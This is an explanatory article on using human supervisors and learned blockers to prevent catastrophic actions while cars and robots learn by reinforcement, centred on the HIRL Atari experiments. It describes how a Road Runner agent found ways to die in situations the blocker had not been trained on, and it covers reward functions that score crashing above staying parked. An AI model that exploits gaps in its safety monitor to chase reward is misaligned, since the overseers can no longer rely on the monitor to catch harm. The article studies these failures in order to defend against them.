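# Human Intervention as a Safeguard While Cars and Robots Learn by Reinforcement

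## Why is it dangerous for a car or robot to learn by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. Nobody shows it the right answer. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the behaviour that has scored best. The method has produced programs that play the board game Go at champion level and racing drones that beat human pilots. A game-playing program can lose millions of times without hurting anyone, but a car learning this way on a real road, or a robot learning near people, could injure someone with its early mistakes.

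One precaution is to have a human supervisor watch the agent and block or replace any dangerous action before the machine carries it out. Blocking or replacing an action in this way is called an intervention. This supervision is laborious, but it is used because the agent learns by trial and error.

### How the agent learns

Suppose a car must drive 100 metres along a street where a delivery van has stopped in the lane. Ten times a second, the agent reads the state of the world, which includes the car's position and speed, the distance to the van and perhaps a camera image. It then picks an action, here a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number engineers designed to measure how well the drive is going. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*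 (2024) uses a typical design: 1.5 points for each unit of progress along the lane, a speed bonus with a weight of 0.5, 10 points for reaching the destination and minus 5 for a collision.

The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the agent looks. By a rule of thumb in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a γ of 0.95 gives a horizon of about two seconds when the agent makes ten decisions a second. A collision three seconds away, with a reward of −5, then counts as only about −1.1 in the current decision. With a γ of 0.99, it counts as −3.7.

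A value function estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given state. The Q function does the same for a state and an action together, so an agent with accurate Q values could drive simply by choosing the action with the highest one. The values start out wrong and experience corrects them. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r, arrives in state s′ and makes this adjustment:

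Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here η is the step size, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest estimated value would learn nothing about its other options, so it has to explore. The simplest method is to take a random action with some small probability. If that probability is 0.1 and a car makes ten decisions a second, one decision a second will be random on average. Other methods add a bonus to the reward for actions the agent has seldom tried, which on a street would include most of the actions that sensible drivers avoid.

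Experience on a real machine is slow to collect, so many algorithms store each step's state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly. Only off-policy algorithms, including Q-learning, can do this, because they can learn from actions that a different policy chose, such as an older version of the agent or a human driver. On-policy algorithms need data from the current policy. This difference matters when a person takes the wheel, because the recorded actions are then no longer the agent's own.

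### Why the harm comes before the lesson

Suppose the car can only brake, hold its speed or accelerate, and the only reward is the collision penalty. Braking at the far point prevents a collision, but at the near point the van is so close that all three actions end in one. Every Q value starts at zero, so at the far point holding speed has the same value as braking. The car holds its speed, reaches the near point and hits the van. With η set to 1, the Q value of the action it took at the near point drops to minus 5. The other two are still zero, and because the update for the far point uses the highest of the three, the value of holding speed there stays at zero.

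The car has to hit the van twice more before all three values are at −5. The value of holding speed at the far point can fall only after that, to 0.95 × (−5) = −4.75. Without a replay buffer, this correction requires a fourth collision, because the car must pass from the far point to the near point once more. A buffer prevents only the fourth collision.

Real agents use neural networks, which apply lessons from one situation to similar ones, so they don't need to try every combination of situation and action. But they still need a first bad experience to learn from. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, explain that without prior knowledge, a model-free agent (one that builds no model of how the world works) will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or a similar one. The proof that Q-learning's table of values converges to the right ones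 even assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including accelerating at full throttle behind a stationary van. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports that current methods need thousands or millions of samples, with catastrophic failures along the way.

Most learning theory defines success in a way that obscures this problem. The usual standard, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, is that an agent's average shortfall per decision, measured against the best policy, should go to zero. An agent whose collisions grew with the square root of its decisions would meet that standard, even though it would crash a thousand times in a million decisions. They propose instead to multiply together each decision's probability of avoiding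 catastrophe, which gives the chance of getting through the whole of training without one. A car that is 99.99% safe at each decision has a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 decisions, which take less than 17 minutes at ten a second.

Agents that build a model of the world can partly avoid this problem, because they could infer a danger from safe experience. Saunders and colleagues give the example of chemists, who avoid some compounds that have never harmed anyone. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a set of plausible models of the machine's dynamics and looks for a policy that respects the safety limits even under the worst of them. This helps to the extent that the set includes a model close to the true dynamics. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) note in *SafeExplorer* that no method can guarantee safety at every step of training if the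 designers know nothing about the dynamics beforehand.

### Why a bigger penalty does not solve it

A penalty of 5 points for a collision looks low. If the unit of progress is a metre, and the speed bonus is left out, a car that drives 50 metres and then hits the van earns 75 − 5 = 70 points, while a car that never leaves its parking space earns nothing. This kind of mistake is common. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) ran the same comparison on nine published reward functions, and seven gave a higher score to crashing halfway than to staying parked. They also calculated the crash rate at which each function scores driving and staying parked equally. For all nine, that rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

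Fixing the reward requires a very large penalty for crashing. On the 100-metre street, a successful trip earns 160 points. The penalty has to be about 160 million points for driving to be worthwhile only when the car crashes less than once in a million trips, or once in 100,000 kilometres. A beginner that crashes often then scores best by not moving at all, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm can get stuck doing this. One of their remedies is a penalty that starts small and grows as the driving improves. Early collisions then lose the car few points, which is tolerable only in a simulator.

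A car or robot learning by trial and error is penalized for a collision only after it happens, so even a large penalty can't prevent the first one. The penalty can make later collisions less likely, but it may not end them. Saunders and colleagues found that agents in Atari games never stopped causing catastrophes, even under heavy penalties.

### Which mistakes count, and when

No agent can learn without mistakes, so a safeguard should block only some of them. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the supervisor considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the very start of training. The supervisor can let a learning car crawl along the street, which is only poor driving, but hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues instead define catastrophe as irreparable harm, and give the crash of a robotic vehicle as an example. The two definitions mostly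 agree in practice, but the first has the advantage that nobody needs to define harm before training begins.

The timing of the harm also matters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates training-time safety, which rules out unsafe exploration while the agent learns, from deployment safety, which concerns the final policy. A car that hits the van 200 times in training and never afterwards is safe only in the second sense. Conversely, a supervisor who catches every error may keep training free of collisions but end up with a car that cannot drive alone. For legged robots, Daneshmand and colleagues argue that training on real hardware depends less on the final reward than on the number of falls needed to reach it, since each fall can break the machine or injure a bystander.

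### Safeguards that do without a supervisor

The most popular alternative is to let the agent crash in a simulator. Modern simulators run thousands of robots in parallel, and robots using policies trained in simulation have walked over rough terrain and won drone races. But *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that no simulator is perfect. Friction, battery voltage and the flex of a joint can all differ from the model, and a policy may score well by exploiting the simulator's errors, which makes it dangerous to transfer to the real machine. Safety matters most in tasks that involve people, but human behaviour is among the hardest things to reproduce, so simulated people tend to follow fixed patterns with simple reactions.

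Engineers can also have the agent imitate a competent driver's demonstrations before it explores. Its first policy is then far safer than a random one, but small errors take the car into situations that the demonstrator never visited, where the next error is likely to be larger. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that for continuous controls such as steering, the error in execution can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable and the expert is smooth and predictable. This result applies to simple imitators. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better in their experiments, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. If the system may be unstable, however, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid this exponential growth. Any trial-and-error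 learning after the imitation phase can also bring back catastrophic actions.

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a second signal, called a cost, and seeks the highest return among policies whose expected total cost stays below a limit. Because the limit applies only to the expected cost, a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip still permits an average of one collision in every ten trips. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore regard such methods as suited to tasks where some failures are tolerable. Stricter versions have proofs that the agent respects the limits throughout learning, but the two that Plaut and colleagues examine assume that the agent already knows a safe policy, observes the safety costs and periodically returns to a fresh start.

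A shield is a program that checks an agent's actions and passes only the safe ones to the machine. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the method, describes how engineers compute a shield from a model of the environment in which they mark forbidden states, such as a collision. A program works backwards from these, adding every state from which the agent might be unable to avoid a collision, until it finds no more. In the street with the van, this calculation would mark the near point as dangerous before the car moved. In a simulated delivery task in the review, a drone with a shield never collided and learned faster than one without. The safety guarantee holds during and after training, but only as far as the model is correct. A shield cannot help if the vision system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper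 proposing the method, had already named the need for a model of unsafe actions as its main downside.

### The case for a human supervisor

Constraints and shields both need danger defined in a form that a computer can evaluate, as a cost or a list of forbidden states, but people can recognise danger without such a definition. A driver who sees the door of the van begin to swing open will slow down without ever having formulated a rule about doors. Saunders and colleagues rely on this ability in their scheme, where a catastrophe is whatever the human supervisor decides to block, without further definition. They doubt that a hand-written program could replace the supervisor's judgement in settings where accidents take many forms. A licensed driver sits beside a human learner for the same reason.

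An agent that learns only from its own actions must try an action to find out whether it leads to "paradise or disaster", as Plaut and colleagues put it, and may do harm in the process, whereas a mentor can tell it beforehand. People can also notice when an attempt is safe but getting nowhere, which *UniIntervene* (2026), a study of robot training, observes that safety constraints do not detect. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), has software decide when to step in and what to do, but keeps human takeover, in which a person controls the robot for a time, as the last resort.

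Human intervention works only if the person can act in time, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres every second. Saunders and colleagues exclude tasks that are inherently too fast for a human to intervene.

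## How does a person stop an unsafe action during training?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's chosen action goes straight to the motors. With human supervision, a person controls a switch between the agent and the motors.

### One control step

Take again the car that is approaching a delivery van stopped in its lane. The agent reads the state and proposes an action, say to hold its speed. The supervisor, hands on the wheel, either lets the proposal pass or intervenes and brakes. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, write the result as a single rule:

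executed action = I × human action + (1 − I) × proposed action

Here I is 1 if the supervisor intervenes and 0 if not, so the car always carries out one of the two actions in full. The computer then records the state, the proposed action, the value of I and, if the supervisor intervened, the human action. It keeps rejected proposals because the learning algorithm can compare them with what the supervisor did instead.

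The recorded driving belongs neither to the agent nor to the supervisor alone. It comes from a mixed policy, which gives each action a in state s the probability

π_mixed(a|s) = π_agent(a|s) × (1 − I(s,a)) + π_human(a|s) × G(s)

where G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes something the supervisor will reject. Suppose that an untrained agent brakes with probability 0.2, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.5. The supervisor rejects only acceleration, and responds to it by braking nine times in ten and holding speed the tenth time. G is then 0.5. The car brakes with probability 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, holds its speed with probability 0.35 and never accelerates. Anyone watching would see a fairly careful car, although the agent on its own would accelerate towards the van half the time.

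The rule assumes that the supervisor judges each proposal before the machine acts on it. Saunders and colleagues came close to this by slowing down their Atari games. Nobody can inspect a proposed steering angle at ten decisions a second, so the supervisor of a real car watches the road and the car's movement and reacts to actions that have already taken effect. Li and colleagues point out that the supervisor therefore often intervenes some steps after the mistake, when the agent may already be proposing the right correction.

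Erratic agents make this worse. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, removed the random component from their agent's actions because supervisors found the jitter tiring to monitor and correct. When they restored the randomness for comparison, people reported that the car oscillated and that they struggled to respond when it suddenly headed for the side of the road. Reducing randomness makes the agent easier to supervise, but it also reduces exploration.

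### Vetoing a single action

The smallest intervention replaces one action and lets the agent choose the next. In Saunders and colleagues' scheme, the supervisor sees the state and the proposed action, and if the action is catastrophic, sends the machine a safe one instead. For a blocked action, the agent receives a penalty in place of the reward it would have earned. The computer records the state, the proposed action and whether the supervisor blocked it.

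A veto works against actions that do harm in one step, such as opening a gripper above someone's foot. The supervisor doesn't need to be skilled at the task, but must recognise imminent danger and know one action that averts it. The labels show what the agent must not do but contain little about how to do the task well.

### Taking over for a stretch

Getting a car out of trouble often takes several seconds of coordinated steering and braking. In a takeover, the supervisor controls the machine for that whole stretch and then hands it back. The idea of uninterrupted control came from problems with an earlier imitation method called DAgger. One version of DAgger makes a weighted random choice at every step between sending the machine the human's action and sending it the agent's. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that a driver experiences this as lag in the controls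 and starts to overcorrect, much as a pilot can set an aircraft oscillating while trying to steady it. In another version, the person only labels the correct actions and never controls the machine. Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) note in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* that this leaves nobody to prevent a crash.

A person who takes over demonstrates how to get from a bad situation that the agent got itself into back to a safe one. Ordinary demonstrations miss these situations. Kelly and colleagues kept only the recoveries. Peng and colleagues also kept the agent's unsupervised driving, and during a takeover they recorded both what the person did and what the agent would have done. A takeover demands more of the supervisor than a veto does, because the supervisor must be able to perform the task.

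Some systems mix the person's action with the policy's instead of switching between them. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), by Smith, Sun and colleagues, a robot arm executes a weighted average of the two during an intervention. The policy's weight is high when its action is close to the person's and the scene resembles its training data, and it drops as the person pushes the controls harder. On two real tasks, policies trained this way succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than policies trained with full takeovers, although two of the researchers supplied the corrections. Even when the person pushes as hard as possible, the policy's weight fades over several steps, which is harmless when a robot is scooping almonds but would be dangerous in a car heading for a van.

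### Ending the attempt

The supervisor can also end the attempt. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a small electric car this way on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The automation disengaged as soon as the safety driver touched the brake, throttle or steering, switched off the autonomous mode or pressed the emergency stop. That ended the episode, and the driver then steered the car back to the middle of the lane, which took about ten seconds.

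This was physically a takeover, but the agent learned nothing from how the driver steered. The reward was forward speed for as long as the episode lasted, so the agent learned from each stop only how far it had got. Such a signal is easy to collect but contains very little information. It can also be misleading, because drivers also stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's mistakes, such as another driver wanting to use the road. For these cases, Kendall and colleagues gave the driver an "undo" command that restored the agent to its condition before the episode.

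Ending an attempt is safe only if the machine can stop safely. A slow car on a private road can halt, but a drone that cuts its motors in mid-air will fall. Li and colleagues add that real machines can't be reset instantly like a simulator, so every stop takes time and human work. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used takeovers to train a robot hand but allowed only an emergency stop during testing. The operator could halt the robot but not rescue the attempt, and a dropped object counted as a failure.

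### Answering a request for help

In the remaining form of intervention, the machine asks for help before it acts. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) analyse an agent that can ask a mentor at any step what the mentor would do. They prove that the agent can learn to perform nearly as well as the mentor, even when some errors cannot be undone, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

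The data are valuable because they show the right action in the situations the agent knew least about. The proof depends on the agent being able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar by measuring how far the current state lies from those it has seen. It also assumes that the situation doesn't change while the agent waits for the mentor's reply. A robot arm can pause while the mentor looks up from other work, but a car in traffic keeps moving.

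### Who decides when control changes hands

Researchers call a system human-gated if the person decides when to intervene, and robot-gated if the machine does. The first term comes from Kelly and colleagues, who named their method Human-Gated DAgger. In their method, the human supervisor takes control whenever they judge that the car has left the set of safe states, and nobody has to write down which states are safe. The drawback is that someone must watch all the time.

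Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, object that this is impractical when a few people oversee many robots. Their robots request help when a situation is novel or risky. The researchers measure novelty by training several versions of the policy on different samples of the data and checking how much the versions disagree. Risk is an estimate of how likely the robot is to fail at the task, and it catches moments that are familiar but delicate, such as bringing a fork close to someone's mouth.

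They also count what the requests cost the supervisor:

burden = number of handovers × (switching delay + length of each intervention)

If each switch adds 20 time steps to the person's burden, ten interventions of 30 steps make a total burden of 500 steps. Three interventions of 100 steps provide the same help with a burden of 360. The robot therefore takes control back only when its estimated risk is well below the level that triggered the request, so interventions are fewer and longer. In a trial, ten people each oversaw three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. The robots performed 80% better than they did with the next best algorithm, and the people performed 58% better on their own task.

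This saves a lot of attention, but it removes the protection against dangers that the machine fails to detect. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe a driving simulation in which the car in front turned sharply to the right. The human expert saw that the agent needed help, but the agent's uncertainty measure gave no warning of the safety violation. In another run, the same measure triggered a request for help on a curve that the agent was handling well. Cai and colleagues propose a better trigger, trained on human interventions, rather than a return to constant watching. Peng and colleagues are more wary of robot-gated control in vehicles, because anyone sitting in the car would be exposed to whatever the agent did without requesting help. Their case is stronger for a car that is still learning, since present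 evidence supports using requests for help to supplement a watching driver but not to replace one.

### What makes people intervene

People sometimes intervene because a robot is making no progress, even if nothing is unsafe. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They all knew how to operate robots remotely, and they tended to step in when the robot stalled. The researchers had asked them to intervene when it was failing or making too little progress, which partly explains this. By the study's measure of value, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections.

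Some teams therefore give the supervisor a written rule. Yin and colleagues had their operator take over only when the robot was about to leave its workspace or drop the object, and return control as soon as the danger had passed. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) calls for more restraint. After a severe deviation, the operator lets the robot explore within its safety boundaries until time runs out, and gives a complete demonstration only after five failed episodes in a row. Operators can't follow this rule strictly, according to the study. Such rules make the records easier to interpret. A takeover under Yin and colleagues' rule means that something was about to go wrong, whereas a *Q-OIL* participant may have taken over only because the robot was slow.

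### Wheels, buttons and pedals

The controls determine how quickly a person can take over and how smoothly control returns to the agent. In the test car of Kelly and colleagues, the driver took control by turning the steering wheel and gave it back by pressing a button. Turning the wheel also started the correction, so the driver lost no time. In the simulator of Li and colleagues, the driver first pressed a paddle beside the wheel, then steered and used the pedals. Peng and colleagues tried a racing wheel, a gamepad and a keyboard, with a button that the person held down throughout the takeover. Goecks and colleagues used a joystick trigger in the same way for a simulated drone.

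If a person must hold down a button to keep control, they can't forget to return control to the agent. But if their finger slips in the middle of a manoeuvre, the agent starts driving again. A switch that stays on until it is pressed again keeps the person in control after a slip, though they may forget to turn it off and leave the agent idle until someone notices.

Robot arms need other controls, because a gripper can move in three directions and turn about three axes. A 3D mouse, a knob that the operator pushes, lifts and twists, covers all six. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) use one to correct arms that assemble furniture and computer parts. Yin and colleagues use a 3D mouse for the arm and a sensor glove for a robot hand with 16 joints. This occupies both of the operator's hands, so the operator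 switches control with a foot pedal. The pedal's position also labels each time step as human or autonomous. At takeover, the glove is rarely in the same pose as the robot's hand, so copying it directly would make the robot's fingers jump. The first command therefore repeats the robot hand's current pose, and after that the hand follows the glove's movements rather than its pose.

The person who corrects the agent does not have to be the one who keeps everyone safe. In Kelly and colleagues' car experiment, an expert steered around simulated obstacles shown on a display, while a separate safety driver monitored the real vehicle throughout.

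### How much time the supervisor has

Assume that 1.5 seconds pass between the first sign of danger and the moment the brakes take hold, and that the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second. Real response times vary with the person and the situation. At speed v, in metres per second, the car needs

stopping distance = 1.5 × v + v² / (2 × 6)

| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
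|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h (2.8 m/s) | 4.2 m | 0.6 m | about 5 m |
| 36 km/h (10 m/s) | 15.0 m | 8.3 m | about 23 m |
| 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) | 20.8 m | 16.1 m | about 37 m |

At all three speeds, the car travels farther while the supervisor reacts than while it brakes. An agent that makes ten decisions a second also takes 15 more actions during that reaction time, and they may be bad. If the car accelerates at 3 m/s² while the supervisor reacts, its stopping distance from 10 m/s increases from 23 metres to 36.

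These distances determine which accidents a supervisor can prevent. Saunders and colleagues call a catastrophe locally avoidable if changing course just before it happens is enough to avert it. In the video game Pong, a player can keep the paddle out of a forbidden zone by moving it away at the last moment. A last-moment move often can't prevent the loss of a point, because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues expect driving to include both kinds of catastrophe, and consider human intervention more useful against locally avoidable ones.

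Whether a human supervisor can prevent a collision depends on the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle when the supervisor first sees the danger. Suppose a car is travelling towards a van at 10 m/s. If the supervisor sees the danger from 30 metres away, the car stops with almost seven metres to spare. If the van is only 20 metres away, the car hits it at about 6 m/s, however well the supervisor brakes. An instant veto would need only the 8.3 metres of braking distance. At 10 km/h, a human supervisor can prevent the collision from as little as 5 metres away.

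Researchers keep training slow mainly to give people time to react. Kendall and colleagues ended any episode in which their car exceeded 10 km/h, which also stopped the agent from gaining speed while the driver was reacting. Robots often have limits on force and speed for similar reasons. However, some tasks can't be slowed down. Luo and colleagues trained a robot to flick a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. They judged live correction impractical, so they gave the agent 30 recorded demonstrations instead. Kelly and colleagues likewise warn against using their method where people cannot recognise and react to danger quickly.

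Saunders and colleagues note that slowing the environment down may make learning take too long to be practical. A car that never exceeds 10 km/h also gains no experience of how it handles at 50 km/h, and if its speed limit later rises to 50, the supervisor again needs 37 metres to stop it.

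## Can blocking prevent every catastrophe?

A supervisor can block any dangerous action they recognise in time to react, as long as a last-moment change is enough to prevent the harm. But an agent may need millions of actions to learn a task, too many for a person to watch. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a person could do the blocking for a few hours and then hand the job to software trained on that person's decisions. They called the scheme Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), and their goal was for the agent to learn its task without a single catastrophe.

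### Three games with artificial catastrophes

The agents played three Atari video games. In each game, the researchers picked one outcome and declared it catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | The same move without firing |
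| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | A new choice by the agent |

In ordinary Pong, the bottom of the screen is safe, so the ban on moving there tested whether a supervisor could enforce an arbitrary rule. In Road Runner, a coyote chases a bird as it collects seed, and on Level 1 the bird can easily escape by running away. All three catastrophes were locally avoidable, and the supervisor needed no skill at the games.

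### From human supervisor to learned blocker

In the first phase, a new agent played a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Saunders or Sastry watched every frame, blocking catastrophic actions and penalising the agent for them.

In the second phase, the researchers paused the game and used the records of these decisions to build a blocker. The blocker, a neural network of a type common in image recognition, was trained to predict whether the supervisor would have blocked a given action. In the third phase, it permanently replaced the human supervisor, and the game ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours. The researchers never turned the blocker off, in case the agent tried something catastrophic late in training.

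The blocker gives each proposed action a score between 0 and 1 and stops the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose it scores a catastrophic move 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would let the move through, while a threshold of 0.1 would stop it, along with every harmless move that scores above 0.1. A false alarm usually blocks one harmless move, whereas a miss allows a catastrophe, so Saunders and colleagues set the threshold low enough to avoid misses. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent has enough freedom to learn the game. However, researchers can check a threshold only against catastrophes they have already recorded.

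### No catastrophes in two games, many in the third

Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With HIRL there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000, but at the lower rate an agent would still die 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

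The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by several agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A team trying a new learning algorithm on the same task may therefore be able to reuse the supervisor's work.

In Space Invaders, after the supervisor had blocked the agent's shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier, where it received no penalties. It seldom went near the other two barriers, so the records contained few examples of shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would have taken 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. This is easy in a video game, but putting a real car into varied dangerous situations would require a test track and a lot of staging.

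The first Road Runner blocker failed to keep the agent from dying. An agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1 than by moving on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Deaths were rare early in training, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. The agent had found a way to die in a part of the screen that looked unlike the images in the blocker's training data.

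This problem can affect any blocker trained on an agent's early behaviour. As the agent improves, it reaches situations it never encountered as a beginner, so the blocker has no examples of them. Even if the agent isn't trying to defeat the blocker, random exploration will eventually lead it to an action the blocker misses, and if that action earns points, the agent learns to repeat it.

Saunders and colleagues then checked the blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and trained the blocker again. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. A few careless decisions by a supervisor can therefore make a blocker much less safe. In a shorter version of the paper, published in 2018, Saunders and colleagues left out Road Runner and reported only the two games that had no catastrophes.

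### Why the penalised agent kept relapsing

To test whether blocking was necessary, Saunders and colleagues trained comparison agents that received penalties for catastrophes. As with the other agents, a human supervisor blocked every catastrophe at first, but after that the comparison agents were free to carry out catastrophic actions. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe always lost the agent more than it could gain. (The Space Invaders algorithm limited all rewards to plus or minus one, which ruled out a large penalty.) The catastrophe rate fell to a low level and stayed there, whereas ideally the agents would have stopped after causing a few catastrophes.

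There were two likely explanations. The Pong agent chose its actions partly at random, so it might have occasionally made a forbidden move by chance. Or its continued learning might have been undoing what it had learned before. The researchers tested both explanations by counting the catastrophes that a Pong agent with a blocker attempted per episode. They switched off learning by setting the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, to zero. They switched off randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action.

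| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Partly random actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Most probable action only | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not reduce the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions while it was still learning. Stopping the learning cut the attempts by three quarters, and doing both ended them. While the agent learned, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, even after it had mastered the game. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an earlier lesson as it trains on new data. The test shows only that continued learning brings the attempts back, but forgetting is a convincing explanation because the mechanism was already known.

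*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes how an agent can forget to avoid a catastrophe. Once the agent has learned to avoid it, the agent stops producing examples of it. New experience gradually pushes the old examples out of the replay buffer, until nothing in the training data discourages the catastrophic action. The paper's hypothetical example is a self-driving car that must hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that this is bad. A table of Q values doesn't have this problem, because a value changes only when the agent tries that action in that state again. In a neural network, the same parameters serve many states, so training on safe driving can also alter the response to a pedestrian.

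Their remedy is a second network that predicts danger and lowers the agent's estimated values accordingly. Half of each batch used to train this network comes from a separate, permanent store of dangerous states. This prevents forgetting, but the network still needs real catastrophes to learn from.

Forgetting is still a problem in recent algorithms. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars on four kinds of parking in turn, with 500,000 steps for each. An on-policy agent, which can't reuse old data, lost much of its skill at perpendicular parking after moving on to diagonal spaces. An off-policy agent whose buffer held a million steps kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when the buffer was losing its perpendicular parking data. Although the Pong agent forgot a danger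 within a single task, it too was no longer training on the relevant examples. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that agents trained with current safe methods also tend to forget heavily when conditions change.

Saunders and colleagues point out that HIRL avoids forgetting because its blocker stops learning before it takes over from the human. But this also keeps the blocker from learning about new dangers, which is why the first Road Runner blocker never recovered by itself. Some later automatic supervisors, such as *UniIntervene++*, continue to learn alongside the agent.

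### How much human time a blocker needs

A blocker needs examples of catastrophic actions, and a supervisor usually has to watch many harmless actions to see one. Saunders and colleagues use this to estimate the labour. The total time is the time per label multiplied by the number of observations, and the number of observations is the number of catastrophes needed multiplied by the observations per catastrophe:

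supervisor's time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds per observation. The agent attempted one catastrophe in every 166 observations, and the blocker needed 120 examples:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours

The figure is this low because a beginner attempts catastrophes all the time. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone and attempted only about one catastrophe in 100,000 observations. If an agent were already that careful when the supervisor started work, the sum would be:

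0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days

Labeling enough observations to teach a blocker one simple rule would take a person 110 days without sleep, or 333 eight-hour shifts. Saunders and colleagues don't think a person can label faster than one observation every 0.1 seconds, and even at that speed the work would take two weeks.

The formula implies that two safety measures conflict. A car that has first learned to imitate good drivers makes few dangerous mistakes, so the supervisor has to watch for much longer to collect enough examples to train a blocker. The blocker also needs more examples when the dangers are more varied. Learning a single rule about the position of a paddle took 120 examples, and a street has many more kinds of danger, including pedestrians, cyclists and opening doors.

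Some dangers appear only late in training, so a person has to watch for even longer. In all three games, the catastrophes could happen from the start. In another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player can walk off ledges in many rooms, and an agent might need 100 million frames to reach them all. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

When the dangers do appear early, the saving is large. Labelling some 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took four hours, and Saunders and colleagues calculate that supervising the whole training run of 5 million frames would have taken 125. (The numbers agree if the supervisor judges one action for every four frames, which is how often this agent chose an action.)

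### What Atari can show about cars and robots

Atari allows experiments that would be unethical on a road. The researchers could let unprotected agents cause thousands of catastrophes for comparison, and train an agent to seek them out to test the blocker. The blocker's failures are also relevant to real cars, because a blocker that misses deaths in simple game graphics is unlikely to do better with camera images of traffic.

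The successes in games are harder to transfer to cars and robots. The supervisor could slow the game down and see everything relevant on one screen. A safe replacement for a blocked action was always available, and in Space Invaders it was enough not to fire. A car has no such default, since even hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), the lead researcher doubts that a blocker can take over completely from a human supervisor in many domains. If the agent meets new situations late in training, a person must either watch throughout or return whenever the system detects something unfamiliar.

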